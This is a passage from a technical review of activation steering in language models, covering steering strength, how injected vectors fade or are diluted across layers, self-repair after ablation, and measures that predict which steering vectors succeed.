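The theorem covers only activations that come from prompts. An edited activation usually doesn't correspond to any prompt, and a residual layer with large updates could in principle map it to the same output as another activation. The result does show that a model's activations can differ between prompts even when its predictions for them are almost identical.

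### Choosing a steering strength

A steering vector that has no visible effect at low strength may still work at a higher strength. Extrapolating from weak tests can be badly misleading near a boundary, and a second-order correction cannot reliably locate a boundary that is far away. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports that low strengths had hardly any effect, while high strengths produced nonsense or repetition. The threshold varied considerably between steering directions.

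A threshold in behaviour does not by itself prove that the layers have a plateau. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analysed a model with no layers between the intervention and the readout, in which steering changes the scores linearly and a softmax turns them into probabilities. The total probability of words related to the target concept still followed an S-shaped curve. Most individual words became more likely up to some strength and then less likely as a few words took over. The best strength also depended on the prompt.

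Finlayson and colleagues tried to use the boundaries to choose a steering strength. They steered Llama 3.1 8B from English towards Chinese, and for each token picked the strength that moved its activation to the least sensitive point of the neighbouring region. They compared this with fixed strengths on 10,000 tokens of web text, counting how often the most likely next token was Chinese. The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, belonged to no particular language.

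| Choice of strength | Chinese | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations, unscaled | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| One strength tuned on other text | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Set separately for each token from the regions | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best possible for each token | 82.4% | 3.9% |

Choosing the strength separately for each token helped, but most of the improvement came from tuning a single strength. The same paper also reports making Llama 3 8B Instruct refuse a harmless request by moving only the first token of its answer into a region associated with refusals. So a strong edit at one position can work in place of the usual weaker edit at every position.

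Experimenters can look for such thresholds by testing a range of perturbation strengths on individual prompts and recording the final states or scores as well as the probabilities. Averaging over prompts can hide the thresholds. If the output jumps at a different strength for each prompt, the average rises smoothly, and the strength that produces half the average effect may leave the output almost unchanged on half the prompts and produce the full effect on the others.

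## Injected vectors that fade across layers

Two experiments on Llama 3.1 8B seem to show later layers undoing a change to the residual stream. In one, the trace of an injected vector faded over the following layers. In the other, researchers moved states far from their usual path, and the states came back towards it. Layers that shrink perturbations would explain why some interventions fail, but a perturbation can also appear to fade while its length stays the same.

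### The recovery experiment

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (*Detecting the Disturbance*, 2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B Instruct can detect changes to its own activations. They built vectors for ten concepts, such as "origami" and "betrayal", from the difference between the model's activations for the concept and for other words or sentences. They scaled each vector to length 1, multiplied it by a strength, and added it to the activations at the tokens of one sentence in the prompt. The model then had to identify that sentence among ten.

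The model succeeded only when the vector was injected in an early layer. Its accuracy reached 88% at layer 2 with an injection strength of 5, but fell to chance (10%) or below at layers 11 to 20, even with strengths of up to 20. In another task, the model had to choose which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. Its accuracy reached 83% at layer 3 but averaged 47% at layers 15 to 30, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

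To find out why, the researchers compared runs with and without the injection, using three measures:

- the cosine of the angle between the two residual streams, which is 1 if they point the same way
- the ratio of the two streams' lengths
- the projection of the perturbation on the injected vector, meaning how much of the perturbation still points in the original direction.

The cosine returned towards 1 over the following layers, and the projection decayed exponentially. Hahami and colleagues concluded that the network "actively attenuates perturbations", but the paper shows the decay only as a curve, without a rate. It also doesn't report results for the ratio of lengths, or the injection layer or strength for this experiment, although two related experiments used layer 2 and a strength of 6. We therefore can't use the paper to estimate how much of a steering vector survives a given number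 of layers.

### Moving activations to distant points

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) made much larger changes. They recorded Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream before every attention block and every MLP, found the two directions in which it varied most, and laid a grid of points, typically 10 by 10, over the plane these directions span. They ran the model on the prompt "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." At a chosen layer, they replaced the activation with one of the grid points and followed the state through up to 12 more blocks.

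After moves at layers 7, 15 and 23, the states came back fairly close to their ordinary path. After moves at layer 0 they often ended far from it, and after moves at layer 31 they recovered even less. The failure at layer 31 is not very informative, because that is the model's last layer and only one attention block and one MLP remain to bring the state back.

Fernando and Guitchounts call this behaviour "attractor-like", but they caution that moving activations this way may not show how a model responds to subtler changes. They suggest adding noise or swapping activations between inputs instead.

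A further problem is that every move erased nearly everything specific to the prompt. A point in the plane fixes only two of the 4,096 dimensions, and the experiment filled in the rest with the average over all passages and layers. The state could return to its usual position in the plane just because later layers add similar large vectors for almost any input, without recovering any of the lost information.

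### Shrinkage, rotation and dilution

Three processes could make an injected vector seem to fade. The perturbation may shrink. It may keep its length but rotate, so that less of it points in the original direction. Or it may stay unchanged while the rest of the residual stream grows, which we call dilution.

Suppose that the perturbation $\delta$ starts as long as the residual stream $h$, and that the two stay perpendicular. The cosine between the edited and unedited streams is then

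$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\rho^2}}, \qquad \rho=\frac{\|\delta\|}{\|h\|},$$

so it depends only on the perturbation's relative size. It starts at 0.71. The table shows the measurements after ten layers if the perturbation shrinks by 10% per layer, turns by 26 degrees per layer into a new direction each time, or stays unchanged while the stream grows by 11% per layer:

| Process | Length of perturbation | Projection on injected vector | Cosine between runs |
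|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.94 |
| Rotation | 1 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Dilution | 1 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Rotation and dilution | 1 | 0.35 | 0.94 |

With dilution alone, the cosine recovers exactly as it would if the perturbation were shrinking, even though the perturbation hasn't changed. The ratio of the streams' lengths can't distinguish dilution from shrinking either, because in this example it also depends only on $\rho$.

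Hahami and colleagues measured the projection in absolute terms, so dilution alone cannot explain its decay. Rotation alone is also unlikely, because it would not bring the cosine back towards 1. But rotation and dilution together reproduce both results, including the projection's exponential decay, without any shrinkage.

The missing measurement is the length of the perturbation, $\|\delta_l\|$, at each layer. A fall in this length would establish that the perturbation shrinks. The angle between $\delta_l$ and the injected vector would show whether it rotates, and the length of the unedited stream would show whether it is diluted. The measurement of $\|\delta_l\|$ should cover all tokens, because attention can carry a perturbation from one token to others. Injecting random vectors of the same length would also help. If they faded just as quickly, the fading would have little to do with the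 concept.

### How fast the residual stream grows

Dilution can be substantial in trained models. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that, in the layers it analysed, the stream's length grew by about 11% per layer in GPT-2 small, 8% in Gemma-2-2B and 33% in Qwen3-8B. At these rates, an unchanged perturbation loses half its size relative to the stream in roughly seven layers in GPT-2 small, nine in Gemma-2-2B and two and a half in Qwen3-8B. Fernando and Guitchounts also found that activations grow with depth in Llama 3.1 8B.

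*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) offers an explanation for this growth. If 16 layers have each added an unrelated vector of length 1, the stream is about 4 long, so the next layer has to add a vector about that long to overwrite it. If each layer adds a vector whose length is proportional to the stream's, the stream grows exponentially. For example, a perpendicular update 48% as long as the stream lengthens it by 11%.

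The growth can be uneven across layers. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the size of updates relative to the stream drops sharply near the middle of the model and stays low until the last few layers. Dilution is probably slower where these relative updates are small.

Normalisation makes later blocks respond less to a diluted perturbation. But dilution is easier to correct for than shrinkage, because experimenters can set the injected vector's strength relative to the length of the current activation. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) does this, on the grounds that a fixed strength could be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another.

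### What happens to the perturbation itself

The few direct measurements of a perturbation's length give little support to the idea that it shrinks steadily across layers. For example, Jaca and colleagues followed small perturbations through a whole model and found that they shrank only in the last layers.

The evidence for rotation is better. *Steering Awareness* (2025) trained a model to detect steering of its own activations, then injected vectors for 18 concepts held out of that training. From layer 28 to layer 41, the resulting perturbations turned steadily towards a common direction that signalled detection. The training presumably strengthened this effect, so ordinary models may not show it.

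*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) compared vectors trained to improve the reasoning of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, each injected at a different layer. The average shift in the final state was similar for every injection layer except the last, with cosines of at least 0.75. These perturbations therefore reached the end of the model. Some similarity is to be expected, because all the vectors were trained for the same purpose.

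*Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) took a direction from layer 28 of Gemma-2-9B and added it at much earlier layers, where it steered the model about as well as at layer 28. This would be hard to explain if the vector faded rapidly, although the experiment measured behaviour and not the norm of the perturbation.

The strongest evidence for active removal comes from Patrawala and colleagues, who found opposition between neighbouring layers' updates. They took the Jacobian of a layer's update in Llama 3.1 8B and computed the eigenvalues of its symmetric part. About 3,000 of the 4,096 were negative, so the layer opposes perturbations along those eigenvectors. In pairs of layers with opposing updates, the strongest directions in the first layer's update had eigenvalues clustered around $-1$ and $0.5$ in the second. The researchers interpret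 $-1$ as complete reversal.

However, the symmetric part shows only what happens to the component in the original direction. A layer that turns a perturbation by 90 degrees without changing its length has the update Jacobian

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & -1\\ 1 & -1\end{pmatrix},$$

whose symmetric part has both eigenvalues equal to $-1$. The original component disappears, but the perturbation is as long as before. Since Llama's blocks mostly write to different directions from those they read, rotation could account for a good part of the apparent removal. Measuring how long the perturbation is after the layer would settle this.

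### Self-repair after ablation

Later layers also offset much of the effect of many ablations. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the score of the model's original top answer.

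In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, which is called the Hydra effect. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's score, also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

McGrath and colleagues describe two mechanisms that could produce this fading. In self-repair proper, a backup component contributes nothing until the main one fails, then takes over. This response is nonlinear because the backup has to switch on. In erasure, a later component always subtracts part of what an earlier one adds, and this response can be entirely linear.

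Erasure alone could produce the 70% figure. Suppose an attention layer adds 1 to the answer's score and a later MLP responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the attention layer removes both contributions, so the score falls by only 0.3. The network seems to have repaired 70% of the damage, although its components respond as they always do. The layer Jacobians already include this response, and McGrath and colleagues found that the effects were approximately linear.

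*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) attributes part of self-repair to neurons that behave like this MLP and part to the final normalisation. The effect of normalisation is nonlinear. If the final state has length 10 and an ablation removes a component of length 4 perpendicular to the rest, the remainder has length 9.2, so after normalisation everything left is about 9% larger than it would have been without the ablation.

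The newest evidence favours a mostly linear explanation. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied how four models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the answer. The researchers gradually changed the signal in these neurons from its normal value, through neutral, to the value for the opposite answer, and measured the contributions of 81 later directions.

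For 68 of the 81 directions, the contribution changed roughly linearly with the signal. Lines fitted to three signal values predicted the contributions in between fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. Of these 68 directions, 52 opposed the main neurons and did so less as their signal weakened, while the other 16 passed the signal on. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response. The response levelled off beyond full reversal, so the linear rule holds only within the range of natural activations.

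A linear rule can even produce a component that looks like a dormant backup. If the component contributes $2-2\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the main signal, it contributes nothing at the normal value, $\lambda=1$, and 2 when $\lambda=0$. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds backups by looking for components that matter more after others have been removed, and tested the method on eight models from six architecture families besides GPT-2. Its results show that such backups are common, but are compatible with both this linear rule and a switch.

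Self-repair also seems to weaken as models grow. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". They removed attention heads that favoured the right name until those heads contributed 0.5 less to its lead over the wrong name. The other components made up for the whole drop in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, but 0.38 of the drop remained in the 12-billion-parameter model.

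Larger models still had useful backups. When the researchers removed a contribution of about 0.85 from the largest model and stopped selected heads from responding, the loss rose from 0.58 to 0.88. Much of the difference between sizes came from heads that normally lower the right name's score. These heads had less influence in larger models, so there was less suppression to release. These results cover a single task, but they are a reason not to assume that repair measured in a small model carries over to a large one.

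If later components oppose a signal in proportion to its strength, they should also oppose a steering vector that strengthens it. Ahmad and colleagues only weakened or reversed the signal, but Patrawala and colleagues tested both strengthening and weakening. When they doubled one layer's update, the next layer opposed it more, and when they removed the update, the next layer's opposition turned into support in many cases. The response was close to linear between these two points, and the opposition began to weaken once the update was more than twice its normal size. Self-repair and the damping of added vectors may therefore be largely the same response, triggered by weakening a signal in one case and strengthening it in the other.

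### Why late injections fail

Hahami and colleagues give two reasons why their model could not locate late injections: later layers need time to turn the perturbation into an answer, and the network attenuates the perturbation in the meantime.

There is good evidence that the model needs time, in the form of later layers, to use an injected vector. In a version of the experiment with five sentences and an injection at layer 2, the model's provisional answer, read from its intermediate states, was right 28% of the time at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20, compared with 20% for guessing. An injection at layer 20 comes after the layers where most of this improvement happened, and only 11 layers remain.

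Damping alone predicts the opposite of the observed result. If every layer shrinks a perturbation by 10%, a vector injected at layer 2 reaches the end of the model with 5% of its length, while one injected at layer 20 keeps 31%. An early injection could fail because it fades before later layers use it, but a late injection passes through fewer layers that could damp it. Damping could be the main cause only if it were much stronger in late layers.

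Dilution could have contributed to the failure, because the researchers used the same range of strengths at every layer. The highest strength was 20, four times the strength that worked best at layer 2. If the stream grew by 8% per layer, it would be about four times as long by layer 20, and an injection of strength 20 there would be only about as large relative to the stream as the successful one at layer 2. The paper doesn't report the stream's length, so it can't confirm or rule out this explanation.

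*Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) provides evidence against both damping and dilution in a different task. The researchers trained steering vectors to reproduce models' gains from reinforcement learning. A single vector recovered most of the gain when added at an early or middle layer, but less when added near the output. Yet one layer after the injection, the late vectors had shifted the average activation more, relative to its length, than the early ones. The late vectors' weaker effect is therefore more likely due to having too few layers left to act on them than to the size of the perturbation.

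A vector added at a late layer can still change the output by directly raising the scores of certain words. It is less likely to help with a task that requires attention to carry information between tokens, such as locating an injected sentence. Consistent with this, the last layer's vector in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* shifted the final state in quite a different direction from the other vectors (a cosine of about 0.21).

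To test damping directly, researchers could inject a vector late, scaled to a fixed fraction of the residual stream's norm, and add more of it after every layer so that the stream's projection onto it never falls. If the model still couldn't locate the injection, damping would not explain the failure. They could also inject the vector early and restore the injected sentence's original activations a few layers later. If accuracy stayed high, the model would already have moved the needed information to other tokens, and later fading at the injected tokens would not reduce accuracy.

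## Predicting which steering vectors work

A steering vector can change a model's output and still move the behaviour in the wrong direction. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), vectors raised the score of the intended answer on average but lowered it for 29% to 43% of prompts, depending on the type of prompt used to build the vector.

The layer Jacobians give a simple condition for success. Let $m$ be the score of the desired answer minus that of the undesired one, and let $p_l$ be the gradient of $m$ with respect to the residual stream at layer $l$. Adding a vector $v$ at strength $\alpha$ changes $m$ by about

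$$\alpha\,p_l^\top v.$$

A weak vector works reliably if this product is positive on nearly every prompt. The vector is the same for all prompts but $p_l$ varies, so steering can fail because later layers respond so differently from prompt to prompt that the sign is unpredictable. It can also fail because $v$ is a poor estimate of the behaviour's direction. Two studies from 2026 favour the first explanation and link failure to high sensitivity. Other researchers have looked only at the activations used to build $v$.

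### Two scores for each layer

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, looked for measurements that would tell experimenters where to steer before they try it. One is a sensitivity score. Let $g$ be the map from the residual stream at layer $l$ to the output scores, one for every token in the vocabulary. Billa adds a random vector 1% as long as the stream, measures how far the scores move, and divides by the length of the added vector:

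$$s_l=\frac1{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\frac{\|g(h_l+r\,\epsilon_k)-g(h_l)\|}{r}, \qquad r=0.01\,\|h_l\|,$$

where the $\epsilon_k$ are ten random directions of length 1.

The alternative predictor is how readily the output matrix decodes the concept at that layer. Billa measures this with the logit lens, which skips the remaining layers and applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to the stream at layer $l$. Billa then counts how often the right answer gets the highest score, which we can call lens accuracy.

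The main tests used Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, and five families of prompts with one-token answers, such as "2 + 5 =" and "Paris is the capital of". At each layer, Billa subtracted the average activation on other prompts from the average on prompts with one chosen answer. Billa then added this difference to the other prompts and measured how much the probability of the chosen answer rose. The table gives the correlations with this steering effect across layers:

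| Prompt family | Sensitivity | Lens accuracy | Lens accuracy, adjusted for layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word changes | −0.744 | +0.871 | +0.809 |
| Sequences | −0.830 | +0.814 | +0.869 |
| Arithmetic | −0.990 | +0.719 | +0.688 |
| Analogies | −0.923 | +0.866 | +0.647 |
| Geography | −0.729 | +0.758 | +0.372 |
| All 130 layer–family pairs | −0.706 | +0.777 | +0.507 |

So steering worked better at layers that were less sensitive to random perturbations. Some of the vectors are not very reliable, because only four word-change prompts and three analogy prompts had the chosen answer.

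Billa interprets the negative correlation to mean that high sensitivity makes the effects of steering unpredictable. The Jacobians alone don't predict this correlation. If a layer became twice as sensitive in every direction, the length of $p_l$ would double, and so would the first-order effect of the steering vector.

### How depth confounds both scores

Lens accuracy was zero in the first 16 layers for all five families and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. The steering effect also increased with depth. Sensitivity fell over the late layers, from 1,038 at layer 18 to 415 at layer 24 in the arithmetic family. Any two quantities that change steadily with depth will be correlated across layers, whether or not one affects the other. For example, if depth had a correlation of −0.84 with sensitivity and +0.84 with the steering effect, depth alone would produce a correlation of about −0.71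 between them.

Sensitivity can fall with depth for ordinary reasons. A perturbation added later passes through fewer layers that could amplify it, and as the stream grows, normalisation makes each block respond less to a perturbation of fixed length. The score includes this second effect in full because it divides by the perturbation's absolute length. If it divided by length relative to the stream, it would fall more slowly. At the 8% growth per layer that *Intrinsic Structure* reported for Gemma-2-2B, the decline between layers 18 and 24 would be about 7% per layer instead of 14%.

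Billa adjusted lens accuracy for depth by removing a linear effect of the layer number, which left a pooled correlation of 0.507. In geography, the adjusted correlation was no longer statistically significant. Billa did not adjust sensitivity for depth, so its correlation of −0.706 may largely reflect depth.

Even the adjusted figure for lens accuracy is less reliable than it looks, because neither quantity changes linearly across layers. Suppose two quantities are both 0 up to layer 17 and 1 from layer 18 on. After a linear adjustment, their correlation is still exactly 1, even if they have nothing in common except the layer at which they jump.

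The last layer is a small test of whether sensitivity or lens accuracy better predicts steering, because sensitivity stops falling there. In the arithmetic family, sensitivity jumped to 1,469, and steering at that layer slightly lowered the probability of the chosen answer. Lens accuracy was still high, at 57.3%, so sensitivity predicted this failure better. But the lens at the last layer should reproduce the model's own accuracy, which was 65.7%. The mismatch suggests a problem with how the study recorded that layer, which could also have affected the sensitivity score.

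### Comparing concepts instead of layers

The stronger result compares concepts. Billa built 25 families of prompts. Each family had two possible answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia", with similar numbers of examples for each answer. For 23 or 24 of the families, depending on the model, Billa compared the highest lens accuracy with the largest steering effect at any layer. The two had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each family contributes only one pair of values, so a shared trend across layers can't produce this correlation.

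Part of the correlation comes from families where both values are close to zero. Among families with lens accuracy above 0.1, the correlation was still 0.84 to 0.93 in the two Qwen models and Llama 3.1 8B, but only about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B. Lens accuracy also depends on whether the model itself answers correctly. On prompts from the original five families that Gemma answered wrongly, the lens gave the right answer at most 17% of the time.

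Billa explains the result by output alignment, meaning that the steering vector itself should give the desired word a high score when passed through the final normalisation and output matrix. In the parity task, for example, the lens accuracy for "even" and "odd" reached 0.27 in Gemma, but steering had almost no effect. When Billa passed the steering vector through the output matrix, more than 13,000 tokens scored higher than "odd".

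Output alignment treats the propagator as the identity, so it should predict best near the end of the model, where few layers remain to change the vector. Steering worked there in Billa's tests. In Gemma, a vector meant to replace London with Paris changed nothing at layer 13, but at layer 22 it made the model place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris, France".

This kind of late intervention has an advantage when the answer is a single token, because a vector can raise one word's score directly. We can't infer from the correlations where to steer for honesty or a writing style, because a model expresses these over many words and later layers may need to process the vector first. Billa proposes ways to extend lens accuracy to longer answers, but hasn't tested them systematically.

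### Failures labelled chaotic

Billa also clustered the prompts on which steering failed, using five measurements that included sensitivity. One cluster, which Billa labelled "chaotic", had high sensitivity and activations far from the average. It contained 10% to 27% of failures, depending on the family. In the largest cluster, which contained 30% to 90% of failures, the activation pointed away from the steering vector. Billa attributes this to the model not representing the concept on those prompts.

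The chaotic label describes a strong response to one small perturbation. This doesn't establish mathematical chaos, in which nearby paths keep separating exponentially. The clustering used sensitivity as an input, so the high sensitivity of one cluster isn't independent evidence that sensitivity causes failure. About 10% of failures fell into another cluster, where sensitivity was very low.

### The steering Hessian

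Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, compare directions within a layer instead of comparing layers. They choose a token $y$ that signals the desired behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, and define the loss

$$L(v)=\mathbb E\big[-\ln \pi_y\big],$$

where $\pi_y$ is the probability that the steered model gives to $y$ as its first word, and $\mathbb E$ is the average over prompts. The steering Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of $L$ with respect to the steering vector. Its eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, ignoring sign, are the sharp directions, along which the loss curves most.

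The main part of this matrix comes from the downstream Jacobian. Let $M$ be the derivative of $g$ at the steered activation, which is the propagator followed by the derivatives of the final normalisation and the output matrix. The derivative of $-\ln\pi_y$ with respect to the scores is $\pi-e_y$, where $\pi$ lists the probabilities of all tokens and $e_y$ is 1 for token $y$ and 0 for the others. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is

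$$\nabla L=\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[M^\top(\pi-e_y)\big].$$

Both $\pi$ and $M$ depend on $v$, so differentiating again gives two terms:

$$H=\alpha^2\,\mathbb E\Big[M^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(\pi)-\pi\pi^\top\big)M+\sum_j(\pi-e_y)_j\,\nabla^2 g_j\Big].$$

The first is called the Gauss–Newton term, and Azizi and colleagues say it typically dominates. Along a unit vector $u$, it equals $\alpha^2$ times the variance of the score changes $Mu$ across tokens, weighting each token by its probability. Raising every score equally changes neither the probabilities nor the variance.

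The curvature therefore depends on the model's confidence as well as on the layers. Suppose an edit raises one word's score by 1 and lowers another's by 1. The variance is 1 if the words are equally likely, but 0.04 if one has a probability of 99%.

The second term contains the second derivatives of the layers. It shrinks when the model already gives the target a probability close to 1, but people usually steer because the probability is lower than that. In those cases, which matter most, the Gauss–Newton term may not dominate.

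The Gauss–Newton term does not depend on the target token $y$, so a large eigenvalue shows that moving along a direction changes the output a lot, but not whether it makes the desired behaviour more or less likely. Azizi and colleagues argue that sharp directions are harmful because their effects vary erratically between prompts. However, the Gauss–Newton term averaged over prompts would be just as large along these directions if every prompt responded in the same way, so the claim that effects vary needs separate evidence.

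### Steering along the sharpest directions

The experiments covered sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity and refusal in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B. Testing three layers for each task and model gave 36 conditions. The researchers estimated the Hessian from 12 prompts per condition. Its condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest in absolute value, ranged from 50 to 3,727.

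These ratios show that some directions are much sharper than others, but the exact values are unreliable. The algorithm ran for only 40 steps, so it estimated about 40 of the roughly 4,000 eigenvalues. In one condition, increasing the steps from 20 to 80 raised the ratio from 766 to 1,488, because the algorithm found smaller eigenvalues. The tenfold rise in the ratio between layers 14 and 16 in Llama's sycophancy task is more likely a result of this estimation problem than of a sudden change in the model.

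Azizi and colleagues then took the part of each steering vector that lay along the 15 sharpest directions, rescaled it to the vector's full length, and steered with it at ten strengths. They counted a prompt as reversed if the model gave the target token a lower probability than a token for the opposite behaviour. The reversal rate ranged from 53% to 100% across the 36 conditions.

Random directions also gave reversal rates of 60% to 86% in most conditions, and only 17 of the 36 rates for sharp directions were above that range. The paper's formula doesn't subtract the unsteered model's preference, so a prompt counts as reversed even if the model already preferred the opposite token before steering. This probably explains why random directions reversed so often. The very high rates, such as 100% at all three Llama layers for refusal, are still hard to dismiss, but "reversed in every condition"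 overstates the result.

The part of the vector along the lowest-curvature directions that the algorithm found had the lowest reversal rate in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task, when the researchers chose the best layer for each. This supports the idea that curvature carries useful information about directions, although choosing the layer by its result makes the comparison look better than it would in practice.

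### Removing the sharp component

In the more practical test, Azizi and colleagues removed the sharp component from the vector. This component held only 1% to 5% of the vector's squared norm, so the cleaned vector pointed in almost the same direction as the original, with a cosine above 0.974. They compared the two vectors on sentiment, sycophancy and refusal, generating 50 responses per condition. The cleaned vector scored higher in all 25 conditions.

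Some of the differences were large. On sentiment at layer 13 of Mistral, the score rose from 0.67 to 0.97. Qwen refused 78% of harmful requests without steering. The original vector was meant to increase refusals but lowered the rate to between 36% and 44%, while the cleaned one raised it to between 88% and 98%. The gains on sycophancy were smaller. When the researchers repeated those ten conditions with 200 responses each, the cleaned vector did better in all ten, by 0.011 to 0.089.

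A cleaned vector can do better than the original and still fail to steer successfully. On sycophancy, the original vector made the models less honest, and cleaning it mainly reduced the damage. When the researchers varied how many directions they removed at one Llama layer, the best choice only matched the unsteered model, and removing 25 was worse than removing none.

The original vectors may also have been too strong. In Llama, the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered predictions was about 19, so the steered model favoured words that the original would almost never choose. Removing the sharp component cut the divergence by a factor of three to four. Scaling down the original vector would also have cut it, so a fair comparison needs to set the strengths of the two vectors so that they have the same effect on the target.

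Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, made a comparison of this kind using the same Gauss–Newton matrix, which they derived independently. If $G$ is this matrix for a single prompt, with $\alpha=1$, a small edit $\delta$ changes the predictions by a KL divergence of about $\tfrac12\delta^\top G\,\delta$. They look for the edit that raises a chosen score by a fixed amount $c$ at the lowest divergence. If $q$ is the gradient of that score and $G$ is invertible, the best edit is

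$$\delta=\frac{c\,G^{-1}q}{q^\top G^{-1}q}.$$

This reduces movement along sharp directions without forbidding it. A two-dimensional example shows the difference from removing them. Suppose that $G$ has the value 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The table gives the divergence that each method needs to achieve $c=1$:

| Gradient $q$ | Step along $q$ | First axis removed | Best edit |
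|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,\,1)$ | 12.6 | 0.50 | 0.495 |
| $(1,\,0.01)$ | 50 | 5,000 | 49.5 |

Removing the sharp axis works almost perfectly when the flat axis can also change the score, but fails badly when the score depends almost entirely on the sharp axis. Sharpness alone therefore doesn't make a direction bad, and a completely flat direction couldn't steer the model at all.

Wang and colleagues tested their method on three changes of verb form, such as "run" to "runs". For an equal change in the target, it reduced the divergence among unrelated words by a median factor of 1.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.8 in Llama 3 8B and 2.5 in Qwen3-8B, compared with the same procedure without the matrix. The figures for the two larger models cover only early and middle layers, and the advantage was no longer significant about three quarters of the way through these models. This is good evidence that the downstream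 Jacobian can help limit side effects, though verb forms are much simpler than honesty or refusal.

Azizi and colleagues suggest predicting which vectors work from the share of a vector's squared norm that lies along sharp directions. They compared their standard refusal vectors with ones other researchers had built differently. The other vectors had about half the share along sharp directions and produced 100% refusals in both Qwen and Llama, while the standard ones produced 92% and 86%. Two comparisons are too few to establish a predictor.

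### Random directions and the worst direction

Billa's score and the steering Hessian both measure sensitivity, but a layer can have a low value of one and a high value of the other. In $d$ dimensions, a small perturbation in a random direction moves the scores by about

$$\frac{\|M\|_F}{\sqrt d}$$

per unit of length, where $\|M\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm. This is an average over all directions, whereas the sharpest direction depends on the most extreme response. Suppose that $M$ stretches one of 4,096 directions a hundredfold and leaves the lengths of the others unchanged. The average is only 1.9, the same as if $M$ stretched every direction 1.9-fold.

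Real models seem closer to the uneven case. In the early and middle layers of the two larger models, Wang and colleagues found that the effective rank of $G$ was below 0.2% of the 4,096 dimensions, or about eight directions. Their approximation kept only 50 directions, so the true figure could be somewhat higher. If eight directions accounted equally for the whole effect, a random vector would have about 4% of its length in them. A small component along one of the eight could then badly disrupt a layer that is almost insensitive to random perturbations.

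Billa's measure also counts changes in all of Gemma's roughly 256,000 token scores equally, including those for tokens that the model would never choose, whereas the Gauss–Newton term gives such tokens almost no weight.

Random-direction sensitivity measures how well a layer tolerates noise or an unrelated vector, and worst-direction curvature measures how much a badly chosen component could disrupt the predictions. At low strength, whether a steering vector $v$ helps on a given prompt depends on the sign of $p_l^\top v$, which neither measure includes. Computing this product takes one backward pass per prompt, so it would be a natural baseline for both studies. It would be less reliable for strong vectors that push activations across the boundary of a plateau.

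### Consistency of the training activations

The other explanation concerns the data used to compute a steering vector. The vector is usually the average difference in activations between paired examples with and without a behaviour. If these differences point in many directions, their average may represent none of them well.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested steering vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B. Braun measured how well each vector separated positive from negative examples, and the average cosine between the vector and the difference in activations within each pair of examples. High values of both measures predicted larger steering effects and fewer prompts on which steering had the opposite of its intended effect. All the activations came from the same layer, so differences in depth could not have produced these correlations.

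For most behaviours, the vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs, so too few examples were probably not the main problem. Vectors that barely change with more examples can still steer badly. Braun concludes that some behaviours don't correspond to a single direction in the model's activations.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the test to six models, 38 datasets and many layers. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

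$$S=\frac{\|v\|^2}{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_++\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_-},$$

where the denominator is the total variance of the activations within the positive and negative examples. $S$ is closely related to Braun's cosine. If the two members of each pair vary independently, the typical cosine is about $\sqrt{S/(1+S)}$, or 0.71 when $S=1$ and 0.45 when $S=0.25$.

The correlation between $S$ and steerability was 0.76, and 0.74 after adjusting for either the layer or the dataset. The layer adjustment was stricter than Billa's because it gave each layer its own average instead of assuming a straight line across layers. It therefore also removes any jump that occurs at the same layer in every dataset.

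Part of the correlation may come from how Bhattarai and Alhanai measured steerability. They added multiples of $v$ and recorded how fast $m$ rose as the multiple increased. A longer vector makes $m$ rise faster even if it is no better aligned with $p_l$, and $\|v\|^2$ is also the numerator of $S$. Length is probably not the whole explanation, because when they tested the numerator and denominator separately on one group of datasets, the full ratio was the better predictor in five of the six models.

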